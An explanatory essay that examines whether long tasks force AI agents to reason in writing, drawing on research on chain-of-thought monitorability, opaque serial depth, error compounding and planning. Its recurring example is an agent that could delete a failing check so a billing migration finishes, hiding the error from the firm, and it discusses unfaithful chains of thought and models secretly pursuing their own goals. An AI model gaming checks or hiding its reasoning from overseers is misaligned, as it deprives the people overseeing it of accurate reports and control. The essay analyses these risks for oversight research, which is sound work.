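# The argument that long tasks force AI agents to deliberate before they act

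## What does the argument say?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly acts through software and reads the result. Businesses give agents increasingly long jobs, and the agents write a lot as they work, including plans, checks on their own work and reasons for the next step. The hopeful argument is that if agents must reason in writing to complete long jobs, and if this reasoning is how the values they would endorse on reflection enter their choices, then more of their behavior should follow those values as jobs get longer.

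### From language model to agent

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce one token, the network runs once from input to output, which is called a forward pass. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which the input passes through a fixed series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. The network then outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

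Each layer of the network does a lot of work in parallel, but a step that needs the result of an earlier step has to wait for a later layer. One forward pass therefore has room for only about as many of these dependent, or serial, steps as the network has layers. A model can get past this limit by writing, because each token it writes is fed back into the first layer and the next pass can build on it. Researchers use the term "opaque serial depth" for the longest chain of computation a model can carry out between one readable step and the next.

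A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer or action. Users of early models had to ask for it in the prompt. Developers now train some models, called reasoning models, to write long chains of thought without being asked. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed.

A model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that runs the model in a loop, passes its commands to tools, feeds the results back and keeps notes or memory. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a scaffold typically includes working and long-term memory, planning modules, and verifiers that check code, plans or conformity to safety principles.

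Suppose a firm has an agent move its billing records from an old database to a new one overnight. At step 140 of about 200, a check fails because the totals in the two databases don't match. The agent can find and repair the fault, delete the check so that the job finishes, or stop and report the problem to the staff. The agent's skill doesn't determine which it will do, since an agent that can repair the fault can also delete the check.

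The billing job is a long-horizon task, meaning one with many dependent steps that would often take a skilled person hours or days. Researchers measure a model's ability to do such tasks by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent.

### Five premises and a conclusion

The argument below is a reconstruction from separate works, most of which were written to support other conclusions. None of the works named here contains the whole argument.

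1. Long tasks require planning, self-correction and justification.
2. A transformer cannot do this work within single forward passes, so it must write.
3. Scaffolds carry the work from step to step as text.
4. The written reasoning determines the action.
5. Such reasoning brings the model's considered values to bear.

Therefore, as tasks lengthen, considered values govern more of what an agent does.

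A model's considered values are those it states and continues to endorse when it reflects on them, and they need not be good. Explicit deliberation is written reasoning that weighs considerations for and against an action before the agent takes it. The argument's conclusion depends on this kind of reasoning, and much chain of thought doesn't qualify. For example, an agent that works out at step 90 that one column holds cents and another holds euros has reasoned usefully, but it hasn't weighed whether to take an action.

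Applied to the failed check, the premises imply that the agent has to connect the mismatch with something it did at, say, step 60, and change its plan. That takes more dependent inferences than one forward pass allows, so the agent writes them down. It knows about step 60 only because the scaffold kept a note. It then writes that deleting the check would hide a billing error from the firm, and because of that sentence it leaves the check alone. It writes the sentence because the model endorses honesty towards the people it works for, and writing out the options led it to apply that value.

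*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (So8res, 2023), a forum post by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, supports the claim about long tasks. Its examples are large, novel engineering projects and long book series full of foreshadowing. Soares argues that a system that can do such work keeps steering towards an outcome when obstacles turn up, and in that behavioural sense "wants" the outcome. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) singles out the ability to revise a plan as new information arrives. Both works support the claim that long tasks require planning and self-correction, but neither gives a reason why a long task should require justification. An agent working alone with a database has nobody to justify itself to unless its scaffold requires an explanation. This is a weakness in the argument, because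 justification is the item on its list closest to values.

Roger (2023), in *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, is the early source for the claim that models must write. Roger proposed that the first systems able to automate all cognitive tasks would have language models at their core, that these models could not find an effective plan to defeat humanity in a single forward pass, and that they would solve complex tasks through English text. The case rests on the number of serial steps a model can perform. A network with L layers performs about L steps in one pass, but about L × T if it writes T tokens. Even if only one token in ten is useful, a model that writes 4,000 tokens performs 400 times as many serial steps as one that only reads 4,000. Roger expected no model before 2030 to have more than 2,000 layers. He estimated that a person who takes minutes to find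 a complex deceptive plan goes through more than 100,000 serial steps, at roughly a millisecond per neuron firing.

Roger gave only about a 20 percent chance that all three hypotheses would hold if such systems arrived before 2030. He said they might fail if new architectures added internal steps, or if heavy reinforcement learning produced a private language far denser than English. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) later restated the central point in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* as a need to think out loud on hard tasks. But Roger's threshold is a plan to defeat humanity, which is a much larger task than dealing with a billing fault. The arithmetic shows that some tasks need more than one forward pass, but not that the decision at step 140 is one of them.

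The idea that reasoning can affect an agent's values comes from writers who found it worrying. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, expects agents on long tasks to reason about their own goals, with results that are very hard to predict. Lucassen and colleagues warn that an agent good at abandoning failed plans may also abandon its highest goals.

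### Language agents

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) gives the fullest early statement of the two remaining premises, that the agent does its work in text and that this text determines its action. It is also the early work closest to the argument as a whole. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini define a language agent as a language model together with files of ordinary sentences that serve as beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The agent observes its surroundings, uses the model to summarise what it observed, and files the summary among its beliefs. It then uses the model again to form a plan from the stored beliefs and desires. A sentence functions as a goal, rather than as idle text, because the program determines how the model processes each file. Their case requires only that the agent behaves as though it has beliefs and desires,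 whether or not it really does.

The argument's main example is Smallville, a simulated town of AI agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each agent starts with a written backstory, and its observations go into a "memory stream". The model, GPT-3.5, picks out what is important and relevant from the stream. At intervals it also draws general conclusions about the agent's values and relationships and adds them to the stream. It uses this material to write a plan for the day, which it revises as events occur. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking for votes. By evening the whole town was talking about his chances.

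Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design gives language agents three advantages over agents that learn purely from reward. First, people can specify a goal in English. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, but it learned to flip the red brick over instead. A language agent can be told to stack the bricks, and its model can distinguish a stacked brick from a flipped one. Second, language agents can adapt when circumstances change. Systems trained to open chests with keys when keys were scarce kept hoarding them when they were plentiful, whereas a language agent can reason that a key is only useful for opening a chest. Third, language agents are legible, since anyone can open the file and read the agent's goal or plan.

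They also attach numbers. Joseph Carlsmith had estimated in 2021 the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control over AI, and his figures come to about 10 percent once one assumes that artificial general intelligence arrives. The figure is a product:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

The four factors are the probabilities that (1) safe systems are much harder to build than comparable unsafe ones, (2) some systems then receive inputs that trigger power-seeking, (3) this power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses power, and (4) that loss is an existential catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third factors by ten and halve the second, which reduces the product to 0.05 percent. A milder version halves the first and third factors and cuts the second by a quarter, which gives 1.9 percent. These reductions are about two-hundredfold and fivefold, and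 their headline claim of one order of magnitude lies in between. They chose the multipliers for illustration and did not base them on measurements.

Only part of this carries over to the argument about long tasks. The billing agent's goal would be on file in plain English, and so would any plan to delete the check. But the firm wrote that goal. Values enter the design as further instructions, such as a rule against harming humans, and the paper doesn't claim that a model's own considered values gain influence as it reasons. The paper's argument also doesn't depend on the length of the task, beyond the remark that long-term plans need enough memory.

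The claim that text determines action is also less secure than the paper suggests. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that the architecture enforces the functional roles of the stored sentences, but a scaffold could store every task as its opposite and reverse it on reading. The file would then be in fluent English and misdescribe the plan. An engineer who knew the code could still translate it, so the plan would remain legible in a weaker sense. A harder problem is that the model gets from the stored goal to the new plan through forward passes that nobody can read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede this and compare the forward passes to the neurons beneath human planning.

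Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider two versions of that difficulty. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that when a prompt hinted at a wrong answer, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 would sometimes give reasons for that answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that nobody would give a language agent a biased prompt, and that they failed to reproduce the effect in GPT-4. Their GPT-4 test was informal and covered only one model. Their claim about biased prompts looks wrong for long tasks, where the input fills up with tool results, old notes and other people's messages. The instructions can also bias the agent. For example, an instruction that all checks must pass by morning pushes it towards deleting a check that fails.

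They also imagine a future model with goals of its own, which writes a party plan that secretly serves those goals. They answer that the model does not know its outputs control an agent, and that any long-term scheme would have to be stored in the memory files, where people could read it. This fairly described the agents of 2023, which sent separate questions to a general-purpose chatbot, but it fits present practice badly. Developers now train reasoning models to reason before they take actions, as Korbak and colleagues describe, so a model can learn during training what effects its outputs have.

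The published reply by Yum (2024), *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, does not address this argument. Yum grants that language agents would be easier to align with human intentions, but argues that this would also make them more useful to terrorists, criminal groups and rogue states, and that the harm from misuse probably outweighs the benefit. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini replies that the comparison needs a baseline. Yum counts surveillance among the harms and cancer detection among the benefits, but Kirk-Giannini argues that both will advance whether or not anyone solves alignment. He adds that Yum's list of harms omits the catastrophe that language agents are supposed to prevent, and that Yum needs a reason to think alignment would add more expected harm from misuse than it would remove from loss of control.

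Kirk-Giannini has a stronger case than Yum on method. But their agreement matters more for the argument about long tasks, because both assume that the written goal steers the agent. Yum's worry even depends on this assumption, since it is that whoever writes the goal file can control what the agent pursues.

### A strong reading, a weak reading and the gaps between premises

The claim that long tasks force agents to deliberate has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, no agent could finish a sufficiently long task without deliberating. On the weak reading, deliberation becomes more common as tasks get longer. Korbak and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a necessity and a propensity to think out loud. A single agent that completed a very long task without deliberating would refute the strong reading, but would be only slight evidence against the weak one, which describes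 a trend. Training a model to write less could eliminate a tendency to deliberate, but if the strong reading is true, it could not eliminate deliberation on long tasks without also making the model unable to do them.

On either reading each premise can be true while the next is false, and the billing job shows how.

Perhaps the job does require planning and correction, but the model can do both without writing out its reasoning. A 200-step job may consist of 200 small problems, each solvable in one or two forward passes, with the state of the database serving as the record of progress. How much a model can do this way has to be measured. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) tests models on 43 benchmarks with no chain of thought and converts the results into time horizons.

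Alternatively, the model has to write, but the scaffold discards what it writes. A scaffold that keeps only commands and their results would be cheaper to run. At step 140, the agent would then see a failed check and a list of past commands, but no record of why it had set up the check.

Even if the scaffold keeps all of the agent's written reasoning, that reasoning may not determine what the agent does. Wang (2026) argues in the position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that researchers should look for a model's reasoning in its internal states and should not treat the written chain as a faithful record of it. If this is right, the agent might write a careful paragraph for and against deletion after its internal computation had already determined the choice.

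Next, suppose the agent's written reasoning does determine its actions. The agent could write that a check is blocking the task, that its instruction is to complete the task, and that it should therefore remove the check. This reasoning is explicit and causes the action, but the only value in it is getting the job done. So evidence that written reasoning causes an agent's actions is not evidence that the reasoning has moral content.

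Even if all five premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion. The agent may consider honesty at step 140 and still give the deadline more weight. More deliberation need not narrow what researchers call the value-action gap, the measured difference between the values a model states and those its outputs or actions express. "More of what an agent does" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the number of steps or to their share of the total. An agent that deliberates once in a 20-step job and five times in a 200-step job makes more considered choices in the longer job, but they cover only 2.5 percent of its steps, down from 5 percent.

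## Do long tasks require planning and self-correction?

A task can be long because it has many steps, because the steps depend on one another, because mistakes stay hidden until much later, or because it includes irreversible choices. The billing job could have any mix of these features. If it consists of copying 200 separate tables, and each copy either works or visibly fails, the agent can take the tables in any order and retry the failures without a plan. If the invoices refer to customer records, the agent has to copy the customers first, but the firm's instructions could supply that order. But if a wrong currency conversion at step 60 shows up only as a mismatch at step 140, the agent has to reason back from the symptom to the cause. And before it deletes the old database at step 50 to free disk space, the agent has to consider what it might still need from that database at step 140.

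A time horizon doesn't distinguish these cases, because it measures a task only by how long a person would take to do it. Two eight-hour tasks can require very different amounts of planning.

### The arithmetic of small errors

The usual case for self-correction rests on a short calculation. Suppose the agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and a single error anywhere ruins the job. Its chance of completing all 200 steps is

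0.99^200 ≈ 0.13

Now suppose the agent catches nine in ten of its errors and always repairs the ones it catches. Only one step in a thousand then leaves an error behind, and the chance of success is

0.999^200 ≈ 0.82

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation round. If p is the accuracy per step, the number of steps an agent can take before its chance of a flawless run falls to s is

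H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If every step must succeed and the steps are independent, an agent has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy per step, or 693 steps at 99.9 percent. A small gain in accuracy per step therefore allows an agent to complete much longer tasks with the same chance of success.

By the same formula, an agent that makes only one error in a thousand steps and never notices any of them also completes the billing job 82 percent of the time. Long tasks therefore require a low rate of uncorrected errors, which an agent can achieve either by correcting its errors or by making fewer of them. The benefit of self-correction also depends heavily on how good the repairs are. If the self-correcting agent still caught nine in ten errors but only half its repairs worked, it would succeed about 33 percent of the time.

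Both calculations assume that errors are independent, so a mistake at step 60 doesn't change the chance of a mistake at step 61. They also assume that the error rate stays the same throughout the job.

### Is the error rate constant?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord tested a version of these assumptions on data from METR, a research organisation that measures the time horizons of AI agents. The data showed how success fell with task length across 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. Ord found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer. On this model, each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it has a 50 percent chance of success. An agent with a half-life of one day has a 25 percent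 chance of completing a two-day task.

Under the model, an agent's time horizon at 80 percent success should be about 0.32 times its horizon at 50 percent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best performer in METR's tests at the time, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise in the data. He took the overall fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, and that the agents of early 2025 were poor at recovering from mistakes.

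Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis of METR's data added a second parameter, k, which allows the failure rate to change during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is lower. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. Taken at face value, they mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets, as one would expect if agents were catching and repairing their mistakes.

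But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of success against task length can't show this, because tasks differ in difficulty. If half of all tasks carry a 50 percent chance of failure per hour and the other half 5 percent, and neither rate ever changes, the average failure rate among tasks that haven't yet failed is 27.5 percent in the first hour, 20.5 percent in the second and 14.8 percent in the third. The average falls even though no agent has corrected anything, because easy tasks make up a growing share of those that remain.

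Zhao learns more by using repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate within a task is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If succeeding twice is more likely, the failure rate must be rising during the task. Zhao found no sign of a falling rate in METR's data. For the five strongest models in METR's older data release, the runs suggested a rising rate. The newer release gave a similar result for most of the strongest models, but the result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on.

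Even the stronger result depends on the assumption that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a two-hour task, which cannot be tested with METR's data. Longer tasks may be harder for agents than the human times suggest. The 13 and 82 percent figures are therefore best treated as a baseline. To find out whether errors compound, researchers have to follow an agent through one task and vary its length.

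### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The sequence of words was the plan and the dictionary held all the necessary knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the plan.

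They first told seven models to answer without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of having made no mistakes. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 percent, that chance would not have fallen below 50 percent until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so the assumption of a constant error rate was wrong even in this task, where every turn was equally hard.

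One possible cause was the growing length of the text the model had to read, and another was the model's own mistakes in that text. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were still almost perfect when the invented history was fully correct, but their accuracy dropped steadily as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and found that larger models were no less prone to it. They suggest it arises because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

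Prompting models to write a chain of thought did not remove the effect. Only the Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering avoided it. At turn 100, they were as accurate after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. But the details suggest that they were not correcting themselves. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. They also read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers. The models may have avoided new mistakes by working out each turn afresh, but they left the old ones uncorrected.

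Asking for self-correction directly worked less well. Sinha and colleagues told models to check the previous total on every turn and recalculate it if necessary. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context windows and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Checking has its own error rate, which the 82 percent calculation leaves out.

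Written reasoning made the largest difference when the models had to process many words in a single turn. Without it, none of the models tested, including the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, could handle more than six additions at 80 percent accuracy. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Sampling many short answers and taking the most common one, using the same number of tokens, helped little. These models are from 2025 and the exact numbers will have changed since, but the gap between writing and not writing is far too wide to be noise. This supports the premise that models must write, but it provides little evidence about planning, because the models had no planning to do.

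Keeping a running total is also very different from real work, so Sinha and colleagues looked through other researchers' records of failed agent runs for cases in which an agent kept repeating or building on its own mistakes. They found this pattern in about 20 percent of failures on a benchmark of general assistant tasks, 33 percent in a simulated online shop and 48 percent in a simulated household. They sorted the failures by hand and acknowledge that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

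### Reasoning about the next step is not planning

Suppose that at step 50 the billing agent writes that the disk is nearly full, that it has already copied the old invoices, and that deleting the originals would free the space it needs. These statements are all true and the reasoning is sound, but it doesn't cover what the agent will do if the totals disagree later.

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that language-model agents typically follow a greedy policy, meaning that at each step they pick the action that looks best right then. Planning requires an agent to imagine where each action leads, let those outcomes change its view of the first move, and stay ready to revise. They prove that a greedy policy can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose one of two actions has the better immediate score, but the whole reward lies one step behind the other. The greedy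 agent never finds the reward, however large it is, whereas an agent that looks one step further always does. But any agent can fail in the same way if the reward lies beyond the depth to which it looks.

Wang and colleagues' main experiments used questions that an agent answers by moving through a network of linked facts, for example from a film to its director to the director's birthplace. They kept the model the same, usually the small LLaMA 3.1 8B, and changed only how it chose its next link. One version took the link that looked best, another kept several promising paths open, and a third simulated a few steps ahead before choosing. They also built a fuller planner, called FLARE, which searches many possible futures, takes one step and then searches again.

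| How the agent chose | Fell into a trap at the first step | Recovered after its first error |
|---|---|---|
| Best-looking next link | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Several paths kept open | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| A few steps of lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

A trap here is a link that looks best at first but leads away from the answer. Accuracy fell under every method as the number of required links grew, but it fell more slowly with lookahead. When Wang and colleagues forced every version to start with the correct link, the differences between them disappeared, so the first move caused most of the damage. Keeping more paths open didn't prevent it, because the agent still ranked them by how good they looked at the time. Agents rarely recovered from errors, and even FLARE failed to recover from about 70 percent of its first ones. This suggests that on tasks like these an agent gains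 more from avoiding a bad commitment than from trying to repair it.

Wang and colleagues go too far, though, when they treat all written reasoning as greedy. A model can write out what would happen at step 140 if it deleted the database now. Their own results on the simulated household tasks suggest that training can teach this. An agent prompted to reason before each action succeeded 61.3 percent of the time, while a model trained by reinforcement learning to think first succeeded 77.4 percent of the time with no separate planner, close to FLARE's 77.8 percent. It is safer to conclude that giving a reason at every step doesn't amount to planning, and that a model's written reasoning may or may not include a plan.

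What written reasoning adds may depend on which part of planning a task calls for. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave models 1,040 planning problems of eight kinds and looked for the abilities behind their pattern of right and wrong answers. Two abilities explained the pattern best. Operational reasoning is knowing which actions are possible now and what each would change. Structural enumeration is knowing which situations the agent can ever reach from here, and which ones every route to the goal must pass through. The two abilities multiply:

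chance of a correct answer = chance of getting the operational part right × chance of getting the structural part right

A correct answer requires both the operational and the structural part, so a model that manages the first 95 percent of the time and the second 20 percent of the time answers correctly only 19 percent of the time.

Huang and colleagues tested the models answering directly, using a chain of thought, and working inside a scaffold that let them keep notes in files. Larger models and models with a chain of thought were better at operational reasoning, but neither size nor a chain of thought made much difference to structural enumeration. Of the eight models for which the scaffold worked, seven did no better overall with it than with a chain of thought alone.

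In a further experiment, Qwen3.5-27B scored 56.9 percent with a chain of thought on questions about whether a situation was reachable. It scored 70 percent when Huang and colleagues gave it a complete list of the reachable situations, but only 35.4 percent when it had to write a program to produce the list itself. The model was better at using the list than at producing it. In the billing job, a similar agent would reason well about whether a command will run and what it will change, but poorly about whether any sequence of commands can still make the totals match.

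All the models in this study were open-weight, and the largest had 27 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues leave open whether larger proprietary systems have the same weakness. The result still counts against a simple version of the long-task argument, that more written reasoning brings more of every kind of planning.

### Short steps with outside checks

Someone who doubts that long tasks require planning can point out that much long work consists of short steps repeated. A programming agent can change a few lines, run the unit tests (small programs that check whether a piece of code gives the expected result), read the error message and change the lines again. A thermostat similarly keeps responding to the current temperature without needing to plan ahead.

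The arithmetic supports the doubter. Suppose an outside check catches every error in the billing job, and the agent may retry each failed step once with the same 99 percent accuracy. A step then fails for good only once in 10,000 times, and the agent completes all 200 steps about 98 percent of the time. That is a higher success rate than the self-correcting agent had in the earlier calculation, and this agent doesn't diagnose anything. Sinha and colleagues found something similar when they let a model see only its most recent turns. It stayed accurate for longer because most of its old mistakes were no longer visible. This worked because the running total contained everything the model needed to know about the past.

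Some evidence suggests that agents rely on feedback from their environment to correct mistakes. The METR paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reviews failed runs, in which newer agents adapted to their mistakes much better than an early GPT-4 agent. The newer agents still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to look for relevant information. An agent that gets better at responding to error messages can therefore take on longer tasks without getting much better at planning.

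The doubter's case is strong for work that has good checks and can be undone, which includes a lot of routine software work, but it is weaker elsewhere. A check that compares totals will miss two errors that cancel out. Retrying won't help after the agent has deleted the only copy of the data. Someone also has to decide what to check, so part of the planning has moved to the person who wrote the tests. Purely reactive work has another danger that bears directly on step 140, which is that an agent that keeps trying things until the check stops failing can get that result by deleting the check.

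### Which long tasks support the premise?

The premise holds best for tasks in which early choices limit later ones and feedback comes too late to help. An agent that migrates a live system, or designs an experiment whose results arrive after a week, can't rely on trial and error. It has to compare possible outcomes before it commits, and work back to a cause when something goes wrong. A large number of steps doesn't create this need by itself, and a short task can also require planning, since a single command can delete a database. Longer jobs probably contain more of these choices on average, which would support the weak reading of the argument, but the strong reading fails for any long job whose steps the agent can check and undo.

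Justification is different, because an agent working alone with a database has nobody to give reasons to. GPT-5 added more than 2,000 numbers without justifying any of them, and none of the experiments above required an agent to show that it was entitled to act as it did.

Agents have to justify their actions because people ask for reasons. A manager wants a reason before approving a deletion, an auditor wants one afterwards, and a colleague who takes over the job wants to know why the agent left things as they are. Long jobs may involve more such people, because they affect more of other people's property and are handed over more often. But how much an agent has to justify depends on the organisation that uses it. One firm might require a written reason for every change to its billing records, even one that takes ten seconds, while another might let an agent work through the night and ask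 only whether the job is done.

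## How much thinking can a model do without writing it down?

The argument's second premise is that a transformer can't do the work of a long task inside single forward passes, so it has to write down its thinking. Computer scientists have proved a version of this, assuming a conjecture that most of them accept. But their proofs concern problems that grow without limit, while the billing agent at step 140 faces one particular choice.

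### Following five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row and someone keeps swapping two of them.

| Move | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap places 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Swap places 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| Swap places 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| Swap places 4 and 5 | C E B A D |
| Swap places 2 and 3 | C B E A D |

Anyone who remembers the current order of the cups can easily update it after each swap. Tallying the swaps isn't enough, because their sequence matters. If the first three cups are A B C, swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 gives B C A, but the same swaps in the opposite sequence give C A B. If someone keeps turning over a coin, however, you only have to count the turns to know which side is up, and a computer can count them all at once.

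A transformer reads the whole list of swaps at once, and its layers give it a fixed number of steps to combine them, no matter how long the list is. If the model instead writes down the order after every swap, each forward pass only has to apply one swap, so a list of 1,000 swaps takes 1,000 easy passes.

The network can take a shortcut by combining neighbouring swaps into pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. This takes three rounds for eight swaps and ten for 1,024. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, but the number of layers stays the same.

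### What the proofs establish

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from different amounts of writing. They started from an earlier result that a circuit of fixed depth can compute anything a transformer can compute in a single forward pass, as long as the circuit's gates can read any number of inputs and count them. Complexity theorists call the class of problems such circuits can solve TC⁰, and they believe that following the cups lies outside it.

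| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more, and no known practical problem becomes solvable |
| About n | Anything that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the orders of five cups |
| Any fixed power of n, such as n² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

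For an input of 200 items, log n is on the order of eight tokens and n is on the order of 200. The gains in the table follow from the rule

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n))

TIME(t(n)) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. CoT(t(n)) is the set that a transformer can solve by writing about t(n) tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that each token can simulate one step of the machine. Their proof assumes a slightly idealised transformer, but their limits on what short chains of thought can achieve also apply to the standard design.

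Zhiyuan Li and colleagues obtained a related result in 2024 for transformers that store each number with a fixed number of bits. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result as showing that a chain of thought lets a network with a constant number of layers solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise require proportionally many layers.

Nobody has proved that circuits in TC⁰ can't follow the cups, although few theorists doubt it. A bigger difficulty in applying the theorems is that they describe what happens as the input grows indefinitely. At any one length, a large enough network could in principle store every answer in a table. The theorems imply that a given network will fail at some number of swaps, but they don't specify whether that number is 20 or 20 million.

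Korbak and colleagues based a claim about safety on this theory. They treat the chain of thought as a model's working memory, which any long enough serial reasoning must pass through. People can normally understand this text, they say, because models learn to write by imitating human language. The point about memory follows from the architecture, but readability is only an observation about how developers currently train models, and Korbak and colleagues warn that much more reinforcement learning could change it. They expect that many of the most serious harms require difficult reasoning but that some do not, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work.

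### How deep is one forward pass?

Roger's early estimate was one serial step per layer. But a layer contains many operations, some of which depend on others. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed a more careful count in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat a model as a circuit of gates that each do something simple, such as adding two numbers or taking the larger of two. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path through it. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between two points that people can read, measured in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing. In an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens, so the path runs through a single forward pass.

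Adding eight numbers in pairs takes three rounds, and adding T numbers takes about log₂ T. A transformer layer has to add up contributions from all T tokens of the text, and also from the D numbers that make up its internal vector for each token. With L layers, the opaque serial depth is

O(L(log T + log D))

where O means that the depth grows no faster than a fixed multiple of the expression in brackets. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper limit of 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T. At the greatest length of text that the model accepts, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the text adds only 20, so an agent gains almost no hidden depth from having a longer history to read.

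Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a reason to expect that planning needs depth. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve the general problem of planning in a Markov decision process, a formal model in which an agent chooses actions whose results are partly random. This supports the premise for long tasks that require the agent to look ahead.

The figure of 11,662 is hard to compare with the 100,000 serial steps that Roger attributed to a person devising a complex deceptive plan, because one gate adds two numbers while one neuron combines a great many signals before it fires. The figure is also only an upper limit. An automatic calculator that Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote gives 14,856 for the same model because it misses some shortcuts that they found by hand, and there may be others that nobody has found.

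Even an exact figure would only be an upper limit set by the architecture. Training may never produce a network that uses all of its depth for reasoning, and much of the depth may go into ordinary work such as parsing sentences and choosing words. Pavlova, Koroliuk and colleagues (2026), in *A Transformer Architecture Alteration to Incentivise Externalised Reasoning*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to end its forward passes early. It learned to use about 95 percent of its layers on average, mostly by skipping the last one, while its accuracy on questions about what other people believe rose from 47 percent to between 55 and 60 percent. They tested only 60 questions at a time, and the training itself may have raised the accuracy, but the model evidently did not need quite all of its depth. Pavlova and colleagues hope to remove such unneeded depth from larger models, so that those models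 have to do more of their reasoning in writing.

### Erasing the chain

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) ask what a trained model can still do without its chain of thought. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth can reach on it. One forward pass is such a computation, as is any fixed number of passes. They prove three theorems that hold however the model was trained.

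Under the necessity theorem, if someone replaces the chain with text that doesn't depend on its content, such as a row of dots, the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. A model that scores 90 percent on a task with a ceiling of 30 percent must then lose at least 60 points.

According to the depth theorem, no computation of fixed depth can closely imitate the chains that raise a model's accuracy above the ceiling. If one could, its imitation would also raise accuracy above the ceiling, which is impossible by definition. The tokens in a successful chain must therefore build on one another, over more and more rounds as the input grows. The locality theorem shows that one more pass is enough to read the answer from a finished chain, so all the long serial work has to happen in the chain.

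He and colleagues tested the theorems on a version of the cups. Five cups can stand in 120 orders, but a network that tracks whether the number of swaps is odd or even can rule out half of them. The researchers removed this clue by using only moves that amount to an even number of swaps, which leaves 60 possible orders. Four-layer networks that wrote down the running result were right every time on sequences of up to 128 moves. When filler replaced the running result, they were right 1.5 to 1.9 percent of the time, compared with 1.7 percent for random guessing.

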